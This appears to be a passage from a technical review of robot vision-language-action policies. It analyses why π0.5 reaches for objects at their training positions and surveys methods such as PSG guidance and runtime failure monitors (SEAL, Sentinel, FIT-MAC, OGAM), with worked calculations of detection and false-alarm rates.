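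| Pathway cut in π0.5 | Closed on moved object | Closed at its training place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

With the grounding pathway cut, the robot never reached the moved object, so the policy had been using that information to locate it. Cutting the direct pathway more than doubled the number of reaches, so that pathway had been counteracting the grounding pathway. Task completions exceed reaches in that row because they include all five scenes. A repeat with 250 episodes per condition gave the same pattern: 35 reaches with no cut, 0 with the grounding pathway cut and 71 with the direct pathway cut.

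With both pathways cut, the instruction cannot affect the arm. The robot still closed its gripper at one of the two training places in 160 of 200 episodes, including 86 at the requested object's training place. The image alone therefore makes habitual movements more likely, which may explain why the robot still closed its gripper at the training place 61 times when only the direct pathway was cut.

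Another experiment gave the two pathways different instructions. In the orange juice task, the image tokens received the correct instruction while the action tokens received an instruction for another object. The arm went to that other object's training place in 16 of 50 episodes. It never went there when the action tokens received the correct instruction or none. When the image tokens received no instruction, the arm went there in all 50 episodes if the action tokens received the other object's instruction, and in 30 if they also received none. The direct pathway can therefore send the arm to a specific outdated location.

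The pathways are not fully separate. Blocking only the object's name in the grounding pathway still eliminated every reach, but blocking it in the direct pathway had almost no effect (30 reaches, compared with 29). The remaining words may still carry information about the name, because the instruction's tokens take in information from one another. They also take in information from the image, so the direct pathway may contain some information about the current scene.

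These results come closer to demonstrating a level mismatch than the probe evidence did. π0.5's backbone represents something about the requested object's current position, yet the arm competently goes elsewhere. But the signal that sends it elsewhere also comes from the backbone's instruction tokens, so the action module is receiving two conflicting signals from the backbone rather than simply departing from one clear subgoal.

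### Why familiar scenes hide the conflict

When the object is where it was during training, either pathway alone is usually enough for π0.5 to reach it. With the direct pathway cut, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes in the original scenes. In the repeat, it reached the object in 249 of 250 episodes with the direct pathway cut and in 213 of 250 with the grounding pathway cut.

Training on such scenes gives the policy little reason to prefer one route. The limit on how much an instruction can help to predict an action in a familiar scene has a counterpart here. Once the instruction $\ell$ is known, the help that the requested object's position $x$ gives in predicting the action $a$ is limited by how much that position varies:

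$$I(a;x\mid\ell)\le H(x\mid\ell).$$

If the milk is always in nearly the same place when the instruction names it, the limit on the right side is close to zero. Recording several tasks in each scene makes a scene shortcut less useful, but it does not raise this limit. The limit rises only if each named object also appears in different places.

Tests on the original scenes can make the direct pathway look unimportant because its harmful effect appears only when the object moves. According to Zhang and colleagues, *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that removing direct access to the instruction had little effect on success in the original LIBERO tasks, while blocking the exchange between image and language could reduce success far more.

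### Strengthening one pathway and weakening the other

Cutting the direct pathway is not enough to make π0.5 reliable. Zhang and colleagues therefore developed Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), which also strengthens the grounding pathway and needs no further training. At each of the ten steps from noise to movement, PSG measures each pathway's effect on the predicted direction, or velocity, $v$ by removing the pathway:

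$$v_g=v-v_{\text{no grounding}},\qquad v_d=v-v_{\text{no direct}}.$$

For $v_{\text{no grounding}}$, the main camera's image tokens cannot read the object names in the instruction. For $v_{\text{no direct}}$, the action tokens cannot read the instruction. The corrected velocity is

$$\tilde v=v+a\,v_g-b\,v_d,$$

where $a$ sets how much to amplify the grounding effect and $b$ how much of the direct effect to subtract. The researchers used $a=5$ and $b=1$. The correction applies only to the arm's motion and leaves the command to open or close the gripper unchanged.

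Suppose positive velocities lead towards the moved object and negative ones towards where it was during training. The policy predicts $v=-0.2$. It would predict $-0.4$ without grounding and $0.1$ without the direct pathway, so $v_g=0.2$ and $v_d=-0.3$. The corrected velocity is $-0.2+5(0.2)-(-0.3)=1.1$, so the arm moves towards the object.

The main test moved the requested object in all ten LIBERO-Object tasks, with 50 episodes each:

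| Requested object | Reached, π0.5 | Reached, with PSG | Completed, π0.5 | Completed, with PSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cream cheese | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Butter | 50% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Alphabet soup | 42% | 84% | 38% | 72% |
| Orange juice | 28% | 100% | 6% | 14% |
| Milk | 0% | 92% | 0% | 82% |
| Chocolate pudding | 0% | 48% | 0% | 40% |
| Tomato sauce | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| BBQ sauce, ketchup, salad dressing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
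| All ten | 22.0% | 52.6% | 16.6% | 40.8% |

The policy already had the skill to fetch milk from its new position, since PSG changed none of its parameters. The orange juice result shows that reaching an object does not guarantee completing the task.

PSG barely helped with four objects. For BBQ sauce, π0.5's attention did not favour the right object when the instruction named it, and PSG had no consistent grounding effect to amplify. PSG also helped less when objects were moved farther. When the researchers moved BBQ sauce only 12 cm, PSG raised the rate of reaching it from 50% to 100%. For moves of more than 30 cm across the ten objects, π0.5 reached the object in only 17 of 246 episodes with PSG, and in none without it.

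With PSG, average success on the original LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7% to 95.2%. Success also fell on some tasks with moved objects. In one that required putting a bowl on the stove, the robot reached the bowl every time with or without PSG, but success fell from 84% to 40% with PSG. PSG also increased the time to compute each set of actions from about 0.16 to 0.25 seconds.

### Why a stronger instruction can make matters worse

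A simpler correction would amplify the whole instruction. Counterfactual action guidance (CAG) compares the normal velocity with the velocity when there is no instruction, $v_\varnothing$, and increases the difference:

$$\tilde v=v+w(v-v_\varnothing).$$

This difference combines the effects of both pathways. If those effects add in the example, the velocity without an instruction is $-0.2-0.2+0.3=-0.1$. The instruction's net effect is −0.1, and with $w=1$ the corrected velocity is −0.3, so the arm heads more strongly for the training place than it did before the correction.

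Similarly, with CAG the gripper reached the alphabet soup only 5 times out of 50, down from 21. It usually closed on the butter, which stood where the soup had been during training. For orange juice, CAG raised the rate of reaching the object from 28% to 94%, so amplifying the instruction can also help when the grounding effect is stronger. Across all the tests with moved objects, CAG lowered the average rate from 62.6% to 61.1%, and success on the original tasks fell to 87.7%.

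The same problem could limit training methods that strengthen the link between instruction and action. LangForce rewards actions that make the instruction easier to guess. A robot that goes to the milk's old position whenever someone asks for milk makes the instruction easy to guess, so an instruction shortcut could satisfy that objective.

### How far the correction's results extend

Zhang and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation with one type of robot arm. They developed PSG for π0.5, which had retained some ability to locate named objects. When they applied it to π0, the robot reached the moved object in only 6 of 500 episodes.

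The main comparisons used a single noise seed, the number that fixes the policy's random noise. When the researchers repeated the test on moved LIBERO-Object targets with another seed, the rate of reaching the object again rose, from 22.6% to 51.4%, so the gain there does not depend on the first seed.

They chose $a$ and $b$ in tests on eleven development tasks, and the evaluation reused the starting states from those tests. The gain was smaller on the 280 episodes that shared neither a task nor a starting state with the development tests. On those episodes, the rate of reaching the object rose from 18.2% to 42.5%, and task success rose from 13.9% to 28.2%.

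### What other interventions on π0.5 add

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (Swann, Papillon and colleagues, 2026) traced the same kinds of information by activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. The researchers scored the effect by comparing the resulting change in the arm's path with the change a new request would cause. If the new request would shift the path by 20 cm and the copied activations shift it by 14 cm in the same direction, the score is 0.7.

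In π0.5, replacing what the action module read from three adjacent backbone layers gave a score above 0.7. Across the three policies studied, the object's name in early and middle layers determined which object the robot selected, while later text tokens carried information about where to reach. π0.5 also stored location information in its image tokens, which supports Zhang and colleagues' account of the grounding pathway.

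The location information in text tokens complicates that account, because the direct pathway could carry an object's current position as well as its old one. Cutting the direct pathway increased reaching in Zhang and colleagues' scenes, so the pathway must have done more harm than good there overall. The balance might differ in a policy trained with objects in more varied positions.

In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) replaced everything that π0.5's action module read from the backbone with activations from another task's first image and instruction. The arm ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 episodes, compared with none of 200 controls. It never completed the other task, but the replacement had also removed its live view of the scene. They replaced the image and instruction information together, so the experiment does not show which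 pathway redirected the arm.

Behavioural tests help explain how an arm can go to the wrong object yet handle it competently. In nine trials, the requested object was swapped with another, and the object now in its old position was then shifted slightly. Each time, π0.5 adjusted its movement to the shifted object, although it was the wrong one. The policy used vision to refine its movement after the instruction had led it to the wrong part of the scene.

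Chen and colleagues also proposed a training remedy: adding demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different movements in different scenes, which directly raises the limit $H(x\mid\ell)$. In simulation, average success with swapped objects rose from 36% to 59%. On a real robot, success at new positions rose from 3 to 35 out of 40 trials with the same number of demonstrations.

The policy's visual input must distinguish scenes that require different movements. An early version mirrored scenes from front to back, which changed the required movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the original LIBERO-Object tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring from left to right or shifting the objects avoided this problem.

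### Conflicting results on new requests

Zhang and colleagues' result for new requests conflicts with that of the similar target-replacement test by Jiang and colleagues, in which π0.5 usually still went to the scene's original target.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Version of π0.5 | Publicly released LIBERO version | Trained on all of LIBERO, exact version not stated |
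| Scenes and requests | 5 selected combinations | 50 combinations: 10 scenes with 5 new requests each |
| Measure | Object nearest the gripper when it first closed | Committed approach or attempt to handle an object |
| Went to scene's usual target | 18.0% | 86.5% |
| Went to requested object | 1.0% | 13.0% |
| Went to requested object's training place | 78.5% | Not reported separately |

The choice of scenes explains part of the difference. Distances reported by Zhang and colleagues imply that five of the ten LIBERO-Object targets were in one place during training and the other five were in another. In 20 of Jiang and colleagues' 50 combinations, the requested object was therefore in the same place during training as the scene's usual target. In those cases, an instruction shortcut and a scene shortcut would both lead the robot to the usual target. Zhang and colleagues deliberately excluded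 such combinations.

That overlap cannot explain the whole conflict. Jiang and colleagues tested every alternative object in each scene, so their 50 combinations should include Zhang and colleagues' five, in which a third object stands at the requested object's training place. If π0.5 had gone to that place as often as it did in Zhang and colleagues' trials, and each combination had an equal number of trials, about 7.9% of all Jiang and colleagues' trials would have ended at a third object. Jiang and colleagues' figures imply that only 0.5% did, assuming they assigned each trial to one object.

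The different measures could matter if the arm approached one object and then closed its gripper on another, but neither study reports this happening often. The studies may also have used different versions of π0.5. Jiang and colleagues used the developer's public code and trained their own version only when no suitable one was available, so they may have used the same release as Zhang and colleagues. Success rates on the original LIBERO-Object tasks were almost identical (98.2% and 98.0%), but two versions could perform equally well there and still rely on different shortcuts.

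In Jiang and colleagues' example, attention stayed on the tomato sauce when the new request was for BBQ sauce. This does not resolve the conflict either, because in Zhang and colleagues' tests π0.5 linked the name "BBQ sauce" only weakly to its image.

The cause of the conflict is unknown. Running the released version on all 50 combinations and recording both measures would show whether the difference comes from the policy, the scoring or some other part of the test.

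## Monitors that compare outcomes with the plan

When a robot reaches for the place where the milk used to be, an onlooker can spot the error without knowing what happened inside the policy. The onlooker only has to know what the plan calls for, find the milk and watch the arm. A monitor that automates this comparison needs three things:

1. The plan in a form that it can check. The sentence "fetch the blue crate" will do, but a bare skill number, like those in HiPPO, will not.
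2. An estimate of the intended feature that does not rest on the controller's proxy. For the crate robot, this means a way of recognising the blue crate wherever it stands.
3. An observation or prediction of what the controller does, such as which crate it lifts.

The estimate is easy to get wrong. Suppose engineers train a monitor on recordings of successful deliveries in which the blue crate always came from bay 3. The monitor may learn to recognise success by the bay the crate came from. The table compares it with a monitor that recognises the crate by its colour.

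| Blue crate stands in | Controller lifts the crate in | Monitor that checks the bay | Monitor that checks the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bay 3 | Bay 3 | No alarm, right | No alarm, right |
| Bay 5 (red crate in bay 3) | Bay 3 | No alarm, wrong | Alarm, right |
| Bay 5 (red crate in bay 3) | Bay 5 | Alarm, wrong | No alarm, right |

The monitor that checks the bay doesn't detect the mismatch, and it would also raise an alarm if engineers repaired the controller. A critic that has learned the same proxy as the actor is an unreliable check for the same reason.

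*Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) defines a runtime monitor as a function $s(\tau_t)$ that turns the observations and actions up to time $t$ into a number. The number is higher the less the run resembles a successful one. The monitor raises an alarm at

$$T_\delta=\inf\{t \mid s(\tau_t)>\delta\},$$

the first time that the number exceeds a threshold $\delta$. The detection rate is the share of failed episodes in which the monitor raises an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successful episodes in which it does. Lowering $\delta$ can raise both.

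### Rejecting subgoals that the agent cannot reach

The earliest check happens before the controller acts. Some higher levels use a generative model to propose subgoals, and the model sometimes produces states that the agent can't reach. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) trains an evaluator to reject these states.

In one of the thesis's test games, an agent crosses a grid of lava traps to collect a sword and a shield, which it can never drop, and then fights a monster. About 3% of the generated subgoals were states that could not occur in the game. Another 5% or so were possible states that the agent could no longer reach, such as not having the sword after collecting it.

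The evaluator estimates $D_\pi(s,g)$, the number of steps that the agent's policy $\pi$ needs to get from state $s$ to subgoal $g$. After each recorded step from $s$ to $s'$, training moves the estimate towards

$$1+D_\pi(s',g),$$

where $D_\pi(s',g)$ is 0 if $s'$ satisfies the subgoal and infinite if the episode has ended without reaching it. If the subgoal is two steps away, the estimate settles at 2. If it is unreachable, no step ever supplies the zero, so the updates keep pushing the estimate up. The evaluator outputs a probability for each number of steps up to a limit, which also gives the chance of reaching the subgoal within any shorter time.

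The training data must include unreachable subgoals. Hindsight relabelling, which Levy and colleagues also used, mostly leaves them out because it takes its subgoals from the agent's own trajectory. Zhao therefore added subgoals that the generator had just proposed and states from other episodes of the same task. By default, half the training pairs came from within the same episode, and each added source supplied a quarter.

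Zhao attached the evaluator to three existing agents and trained each version 20 times. Skipper, which plans over a graph of generated subgoals, chose unreachable subgoals less often and succeeded more often in new layouts. LEAP, which plans a chain of subgoals, also improved. One impossible subgoal spoils the whole chain, and LEAP failed so often on a 12 × 12 grid that Zhao reported results for an 8 × 8 grid instead. Dyna, which learns from imagined steps, did better on its training tasks when it discarded the steps that the evaluator rejected. Zhao reports these gains mainly in graphs.

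This check detects faults in the plan, but the plan may be sound when the levels are mismatched. For example, "Lift the blue crate" is a reachable subgoal whether the crate is in bay 3 or bay 5. If the crate was always in bay 3 during the evaluator's training, the controller always reached that subgoal, so nothing in that training would lead the evaluator to predict failure when the crate moves.

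Training with moved crates would cause the same problem as subgoal testing. The evaluator estimates what the agent's own policy can reach, so it would learn to reject the correct subgoal instead of exposing the controller's fault.

Zhao argues that rejecting bad subgoals reduces goal misgeneralization by making the agent less likely to pursue a problematic target. This is plausible when the higher level chooses a bad target, but rejecting subgoals does not help when the controller departs from a good one.

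### Testing actions against a written plan

A monitor can also test the controller's actions before the robot executes them. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li et al., 2025) does this for a reasoning VLA, a robot policy that writes a short text plan and then generates movements to carry it out. The paper defines the embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap as the misalignment between the text plan and the physical outcome of the actions that follow. In one example, the plan is to pick up the soup, but the robot grasps the cream cheese.

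Let $\hat\ell$ be the text plan, and let $R_{align}$ score whether the observations over the next $H$ steps satisfy it. The aim is to minimize

$$\mathcal L_{align}=-\mathbb E\big[R_{align}(o_{t:t+H},\hat\ell)\big].$$

If the score is 1 for a fulfilled plan and 0 otherwise, a policy that fulfils 70% of its plans has a loss of −0.7. Ordinary training compares the text with annotated plans and the movements with demonstrations, but it does not minimize this loss because it never checks whether the movements achieve what the text describes. With the smallest training set, the text plans for familiar tasks were 100% accurate, and most failures came from the movements.

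The system is an explicit hierarchy within one network, but the faithfulness gap covers more than mismatches between levels. It also includes failures of execution, such as a robot reaching for the soup and fumbling it. The gap differs from chain-of-thought faithfulness in language models, which concerns whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer.

Wu and colleagues' method, SEAL, works in three steps:

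1. Hypothesize: the policy writes a plan and samples several action sequences for it, ten in the main experiments. Each sequence continues until the policy is ready to write its next plan.
2. Predict: a simulator computes the outcome of each sequence. This step alternates with the sampling, because the policy needs the predicted view after one movement to choose the next.
3. Verify: GPT-4o, a general-purpose vision-language model, compares the initial and predicted final images with the text plan. The robot executes the first sequence that passes.

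The table gives average success rates for policies trained on the largest of three datasets, with 50 trials per task.

| Test | No text plan | Text plan only | Text plan with SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 85% | 89% | 97% |
| Rephrased instructions | 73% | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 72% | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects added or replaced | 84% | 91% | 98% |
| New viewpoint and background | 28% | 25% | 45% |
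| New combinations of trained skills | 16% | 38% | 53% |

The gain on familiar tasks may be slightly smaller than it looks, because the paper's task-by-task results for the policy with a text plan average 91%, not 89%.

SEAL can only select from what the policy proposes. If each sequence has an independent probability $q$ of fulfilling the plan, the chance that at least one of $K$ does so is

$$1-(1-q)^K.$$

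With ten sequences, this is 97% for $q=0.3$ but only about 10% for $q=0.01$. The results for new combinations show a similar contrast. Success at putting the cream cheese and the tomato sauce in the basket rose from 30% to 82%, but in the two tasks that paired milk with another item, it rose only from 2% to 4% and from 0% to 4%. With the smallest training set, SEAL did not help with new combinations (16%, compared with 18% without it).

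A strong proxy can make $q$ very small. π0 never closed its gripper on the moved object in Zhang and colleagues' 200 trials, so ten samples from such a policy would probably all be wrong. The verifier could reject all ten, but it would have no correct sample to choose instead.

### The cost of an inaccurate prediction

Wu and colleagues tested SEAL only in simulation and predicted outcomes using copies of the test environment. When a sequence passed, they set all ten copies to its final state and continued from there, so the chosen actions had already produced the predicted outcome. A physical robot would need a detailed virtual copy of its surroundings or a learned world model, which predicts future observations from past experience.

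*Verify2Act* (2026) uses a learned world model to predict a plan's outcome and checks that outcome against the goal before the robot acts. For example, when the goal was to put a red block to the left of a blue one, it rejected a plan predicted to leave the red block elsewhere and accepted the next plan. The quality of the world model matters a great deal. With a weaker one, verified plans succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 67% for unverified plans. The vision-language model that proposed the plans was already right in 93% of episodes, which left little for the check to correct. Some failures also occurred during the execution of correct plans, and checking the plan alone may not prevent these.

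Verification also takes time. *Verify2Act* added 24 seconds to each planning call, which took 3.4 seconds without it. In SEAL, each GPT-4o query took 7–10 seconds, but running the queries in the background kept the average to about a third of a second per robot step. GPT-4o also sometimes misjudged whether the gripper was holding an object, especially when something blocked the view.

### Watching the robot act

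A monitor that watches the actual execution does not need a simulator, but it can raise an alarm only after the robot has started to go wrong. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, which runs two such monitors in parallel.

The consistency check looks for erratic behaviour. Many robot policies predict a sequence of actions, execute the first $k$, then predict again, so successive predictions overlap. If one prediction passes an obstacle on the left and the next passes it on the right, the overlapping parts conflict. Sentinel samples many sequences each time and computes a statistical distance $\hat D$ between the earlier distribution $\bar\pi$ and the later one $\tilde\pi$ for the same moments. After $j$ new predictions, the score is

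$$\eta_t=\sum_{i=0}^{j-1}\hat D\big(\bar\pi_{ik},\tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}\big), \qquad t=jk.$$

The alarm threshold is the 95th percentile of the final scores from successful runs. This limits the false-alarm rate to about 5% on new successful runs from the same distribution, but it guarantees nothing about the detection rate or about unfamiliar conditions.

The progress check gives a vision-language model a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The model classifies the robot as failing or not failing.

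| Test | Check | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, simulated | Consistency | 99% | 6% |
| Closing a box, simulated | Progress | 77% | 9% |
| Closing a box, simulated | Both | 100% | 13% |
| Pushing a chair, real robot | Consistency | 80% | 10% |
| Pushing a chair, real robot | Progress | 90% | 0% |
| Pushing a chair, real robot | Both | 100% | 10% |

The box tests in the table mainly produced erratic failures. In other simulated tests, where the policies mostly failed in a consistent way, the consistency check detected only 44% of failures and the two checks together detected 93%. A level mismatch is likely to look like these consistent failures, because a controller that drives smoothly to bay 3 keeps making the same prediction. Detection then depends on the vision-language model, which must detect that the outcome doesn't match the task. The chair test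 included only ten failures, so its 100% detection rate is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 26%.

The progress check needed the video. When GPT-4o received only one image in the box task, it raised a false alarm on every successful run.

In *RoboMonitor*, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) trained a faster monitor that takes about 0.2 seconds per prediction and uses only the instruction and camera images. It detected 15 of 18 failures when a real robot packed reels and 11 of 12 when a simulated one sorted tools. It triggered no unnecessary recoveries in 80 trials, which puts an upper bound of about 3.7% on the rate per trial if the trials were independent. On a harder set of recordings, its average precision for failures, which measures how well its scores separate failures from normal operation, rose from 46% with 52 labelled training episodes to 72% with 100.

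A monitor that is independent of the controller can still rely on the same proxy. RoboMonitor learned partly from recordings made while developing robot policies, including recordings of the reel task. If an object was always in the same place in those recordings, the monitor could also learn to rely on its location.

### A separate estimate of the target

*FIT-MAC* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that locates the requested object without using the policy's own representation. One component extracts the target and destination from the instruction, and a separate object detector finds them in the image. The monitor then distinguishes a wrong or doubtful target from a failure to grasp or place the right one.

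They tested this on altered LIBERO tasks with OpenVLA, a widely used VLA. Average success over ten settings rose from 45.9% to 78.7%. In LIBERO-Object, success rose from 0% to 93.4% when objects had moved and from 0% to 87.2% when the instruction had changed. The gains in LIBERO-Spatial were smaller, from 0% to 40.2% with moved objects and from 0% to 37.8% with changed instructions.

These figures do not show that the monitor quickly recognises an arm heading for the wrong object. Its rule for a wrong target checks whether the detector's choice still fits the scene and the instruction, not whether the arm is approaching that choice. While the robot is trying to pick something up, the system counts it as making progress if

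$$\Delta d^{tgt}>\tau_{tgt}\quad\text{or}\quad \lVert\Delta p^{ee}\rVert>\tau_{ee},$$

where $\Delta d^{tgt}$ is the reduction in distance to the target and $\Delta p^{ee}$ is the gripper's movement. An arm moving steadily towards the wrong object satisfies the second condition. By these rules, it could continue until the phase reached its time limit. *OGAM* (2026) describes an alarm that uses the policy's attention to catch such a detour sooner.

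After a failed grasp, FIT-MAC temporarily replaces the VLA with a simple controller that moves the gripper towards the detected target. Part of the improvement may therefore come from bypassing the policy that follows the proxy.

### Judging a finished attempt

After an attempt ends, a vision-language model can also judge whether the attempt succeeded. This judgment comes too late to prevent the error, but the robot can still try again, and engineers can use it to find mismatches in recorded runs.

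*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures and the share of successes that a judge classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.50. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. Models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than the general models they were built from.

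The judges were much more reliable when the outcome depended on how objects moved than when it depended on physical contact. No judge exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depended on contact. Level mismatches may therefore be among the easier failures to judge, since a video can show which crate moved. But the judges tended to predict success when the evidence was ambiguous, as it might be if two crates look alike from the camera's position.

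A judge can also do well mainly on robots like those in its training data. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) fine-tuned an open model on 52,598 episode records. The fine-tuned model reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on new episodes from one robot model also in the training data. On episodes from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 89% of the time, compared with 90% before fine-tuning.

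### How many alarms are correct

When mismatches are rare, even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 2% of episodes contain a mismatch, and a monitor detects 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. For simplicity, assume that all other episodes succeed. In 10,000 episodes there are 200 mismatches, of which the monitor detects 180. It also raises false alarms in 490 of the other 9,800. The share of correct alarms is

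$$\frac{0.02\times0.90}{0.02\times0.90+0.98\times0.05}=\frac{180}{670}\approx27\%.$$

The table repeats the calculation for other monitors.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Mismatches detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 100% | 5% | 200 | 490 | 29% |
| 90% | 1% | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| 100% | 10% | 200 | 980 | 17% |
| 77% | 23% | 154 | 2,254 | 6% |

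Raising the detection rate to 100% barely improves on the first monitor, but lowering the false-alarm rate helps a great deal. The row with rates of 100% and 10% uses Sentinel's results from the chair test. The last row describes a judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.77, assuming it is equally accurate on failures and successes. In FailBench, where 54% of attempts are failures, about 80% of such a judge's alarms would be correct.

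Overall accuracy can hide a monitor's failure to detect mismatches. *CARE* (2026) reports that its monitor was 96% accurate on one task with many kinds of object, counting both unnecessary and missed corrections as errors. If only 2% of episodes contained a mismatch, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 98% accurate.

The false-alarm rate must also cover the whole episode. A monitor that makes 20 independent checks per episode, each with a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, raises at least one false alarm in 9.5% of successful episodes.

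### What the higher level can do after an alarm

Resampling, the simplest response, helps if the controller sometimes acts correctly, but a controller that always drives to bay 3 will do so again. The system also needs a rule for when no attempt passes. *Verify2Act* executed the plan anyway when it ran out of attempts, which happened for 38% of plans with the weaker world model.

The higher level can instead change the subgoal. If the controller follows directions to a bay but ignores crate colours, the planner can replace "fetch the blue crate" with "go to bay 5". *CycleVLA* (2026) uses a vision-language model to check whether the gripper is handling the wrong object. If so, it returns to the earliest subtask that restores the correct target, usually reaching or aligning, because opening and closing the gripper again would leave the robot at the wrong object.

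A system can return to an earlier subgoal without undoing completed work. In one sorting task in *FastHarness* (2026), the reviewer detected that the next action would drop an object outside the basket. The system returned to an earlier subgoal, confirmed that the two objects already in the basket were still there, and continued under closer review. These methods can still fail if the controller follows the same proxy after every new subgoal. Another controller then has to take over, as in FIT-MAC.

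The right response to a failure depends on its cause, which a general failure alarm doesn't identify. Trying again is sensible if the robot dropped the blue crate, but may only repeat the mistake if it lifted the red one.

Stopping prevents further harm whatever the cause, but false alarms lead to unnecessary stops, about 2.7 for every mismatch that the monitor in the worked example catches. Assuming each stop prevents the error, stopping at every alarm is worthwhile only if delivering the wrong crate does more than 2.7 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop. Asking a person to look at the camera image may be less disruptive than a full stop, but that person would have to answer 670 requests in 10,000 episodes to catch 180 mismatches, and would not be asked about the other 20.

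## Monitors that read the controller's internal signals

A monitor that reads the controller's activations could raise an alarm before the crate robot wrongly grasps the red crate, whereas a camera would show the error only once the robot was lifting the crate. The controller's network computes each movement before the robot makes it, so its activations may indicate which crate the robot is heading for while the gripper is still far from both. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes one component for such a monitor, a linear regression that uses a VLA's activations to estimate the direction from the gripper to the target object.

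Reading activations is also fast, because the policy has already computed them. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, trained a detector that took 0.001 seconds per step. A monitor that queried a vision-language model about the video took 2.3 seconds and had lower balanced accuracy (71%, compared with 84%).

Most monitors that read the controller's internal signals detect failures in general. A mismatch between levels can look different from the failures researchers used to develop and test these monitors.

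### Following the policy's attention

*OGAM*, short for Object-Grounded Attention Monitoring, tracks which objects in the image most influence the policy's next movement. It works in six steps:

1. Parse the command. A language model turns free wording into a fixed form, so "VLA, put wine to winerack!" becomes move(wine, wine-rack). It rejects requests that are unsafe or impossible in the scene.
2. Retrieve a reference, which is a recording of a successful run with the same type of action and as many of the same objects as possible.
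3. Bind each object to a region of the image.
4. Measure the policy's attention to each region whenever it chooses new actions, giving more weight to attention that influences the predicted action.
5. Align the sequence of measurements with the reference.
6. Stop the robot if the run departs from the reference for long enough.

For step 4, the image consists of small patches. If $a_p$ is the share of attention on patch $p$, and $c_{p,o}$ is the fraction of that patch covered by object $o$, the object's attention share is

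$$s_o=\sum_p a_p c_{p,o}.$$

OGAM then groups these shares by role:

$$f=(\sqrt u,\sqrt m,\sqrt r,\sqrt g),$$

where $u$ is the total for the objects named in the command, $m$ is the share of the strongest competing object, $r$ is the total for the remaining objects, and $g$ is the gripper's share. Grouping by role allows comparisons between commands that name different objects.

Suppose the shares in a successful crate delivery are 0.49 for the blue crate, 0.09 for the red one, 0.04 for everything else and 0.16 for the gripper. Taking square roots gives the vector $(0.7,0.3,0.2,0.4)$. If the controller attends to the red crate instead, the first two shares swap and the vector becomes $(0.3,0.7,0.2,0.4)$. The sum of the absolute differences gives a distance of 0.8.

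A successful run can be slower than its reference, so OGAM aligns the two by dynamic time warping, which stretches sequences in time without changing their order. Let $c(i,j)$ be the distance between moment $i$ of the run and moment $j$ of the reference. The cheapest alignment up to that point costs

$$D(i,j)=c(i,j)+\min\{D(i-1,j),\,D(i,j-1),\,D(i-1,j-1)\}.$$

For a reference of length $M$, OGAM computes two scores at each moment $k$:

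$$\mathrm{track}(k)=\min_{j\le M}\frac{D(k,j)}{k+j},\qquad \mathrm{comp}(k)=\min_{i\le k}\frac{D(i,M)}{i+M}.$$

The on-track score compares the run so far with the best-matching opening part of the reference, so it rises when the robot detours to the wrong object. The completion score stays high until the run has gone through the whole reference sequence. It can detect a robot that stalls at the start, whose on-track score looks like that of a slow but otherwise normal run.

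OGAM subtracts the average for successful runs of the same task at the same moment from each of its two scores. It stops the robot if the excess for either score stays above $q$ times the usual spread among successful runs for three seconds. It ignores the first two seconds of the episode, so the earliest possible stop is at five seconds. For π0.5, $q$ was 2.04, so if successful runs averaged 0.10 with a spread of 0.02, the score would have to stay above about 0.14.

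### How early and how reliably attention gives warning

The researchers tested OGAM on four policies in simulation, using ten LIBERO-Goal tasks with 13 paraphrased instructions each. Objects stayed in their usual places, and each episode lasted up to 20 seconds.

| Policy | Failures detected | Successful runs stopped | Median time of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 (87%) | 3 of 63 (4.8%) | 10.3 s |
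| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 (87%) | 5 of 115 (4.3%) | 9.6 s |
| UniVLA | 24 of 25 (96%) | 3 of 105 (2.9%) | 11.5 s |
| π0.5 | 11 of 11 (100%) | 5 of 119 (4.2%) | 5.0 s |

The false-stop rates are close to 5% largely because the researchers chose $q$ to produce that rate on successful runs. They scored each successful run with a monitor fitted to the others, but claim no guarantee for new episodes. The monitor caught all 11 of π0.5's failures, but with so few failures, the true miss rate could still be as high as 24%.

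In one OpenVLA episode, the instruction was about a bowl and a drawer, but after four seconds the policy stopped attending to either and shifted its attention to a plate. OGAM stopped the robot at five seconds, preventing 15 seconds of handling the wrong object. For π0.5, the median detection time was the earliest time at which OGAM could stop the robot, so at least six of the eleven alarms came as soon as the rule allowed. For the other policies, the median was around halfway through the episode. The paper measures the time saved against the 20-second limit, so it doesn't show how often an alarm came before the gripper touched anything.

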